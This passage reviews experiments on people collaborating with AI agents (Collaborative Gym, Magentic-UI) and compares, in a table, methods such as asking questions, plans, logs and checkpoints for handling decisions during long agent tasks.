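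In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 real people worked with an agent in 150 sessions to plan trips, analyse tables of data or write the part of a research paper that discusses earlier work. They preferred the joint result to one an agent had produced alone in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data sessions and 66% of the writing sessions. But they also did some of the editing themselves, and people may favour work they helped produce, so the benefit can't all come from answered questions.

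When a language model played the human, the results were less favourable. GPT-4o working alone finished 87% of travel plans within 30 steps, and the finished plans had an average score of 0.591. With a simulated partner and an extra planning stage, it finished only 74%, with an average score of 0.667. If unfinished plans count as zero, GPT-4o scored slightly higher alone, at 0.52 against 0.49. Common causes of failure included agents ignoring messages and repeating questions, so poor communication can cancel the benefit of the information an agent gets from its partner.

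In another test, Shao and colleagues made people and agents take turns, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to forced stops. Professional travel planners and data analysts preferred being able to step in at any time in 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence, because there were only 20 comparisons for each kind of task, but it fits the idea that stopping after every step wastes time.

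In the third experiment, Magentic-UI attempted 162 questions that required web searches, files or code. Working alone, it got 30.3% right. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, it got 51.9% right, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever the system failed to give one, which happened in 18% of tasks. Those answers could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained.

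None of the three experiments varied task length, and many of their tasks were small. The median plan in Magentic-UI had two steps, and most of the software problems would take a person less than an hour. The results support letting agents consult someone, but they don't show whether consultation becomes more valuable as tasks get longer. The experiments also didn't compare asking when needed with planned checkpoints during hours of work.

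### Which method handles which decision

Some of these alternatives are themselves checkpoints, such as the director's review of a rough draft or her approval of an email before it goes out. An event in the work triggers them, whereas a fixed checkpoint comes after a set number of hours.

| Method | Forgotten answer, such as which quarter to chart | Question that only the work reveals, such as a shared email address | Preference formed on seeing a result, such as the bequest | Decision that leads to an irreversible action, such as a mass email |
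|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks when it meets a gap | Yes, if it notices the gap | Yes, if it notices the gap | Only if it shows a draft with the question | Yes, if it asks before acting |
| Questions or a reviewed plan before work starts | Usually | Rarely, unless the agent has explored the material first | Only with a rough draft | Only if someone foresees the action |
| Statement of purpose | Sometimes, but it can't supply missing facts | Often, if the agent reads the purpose as the director would | Poorly | Unreliably, because a misreading does its damage at once |
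| Reversible work with a log | Yes, at the final review, if the log makes the choice visible | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, at the final review | No, so the action needs separate approval |
| Fixed checkpoints | Yes, at the next stop, if the director notices | Yes, at the next stop, if the director notices | Yes, once there is a result to look at | Only if a stop happens to come before the action |
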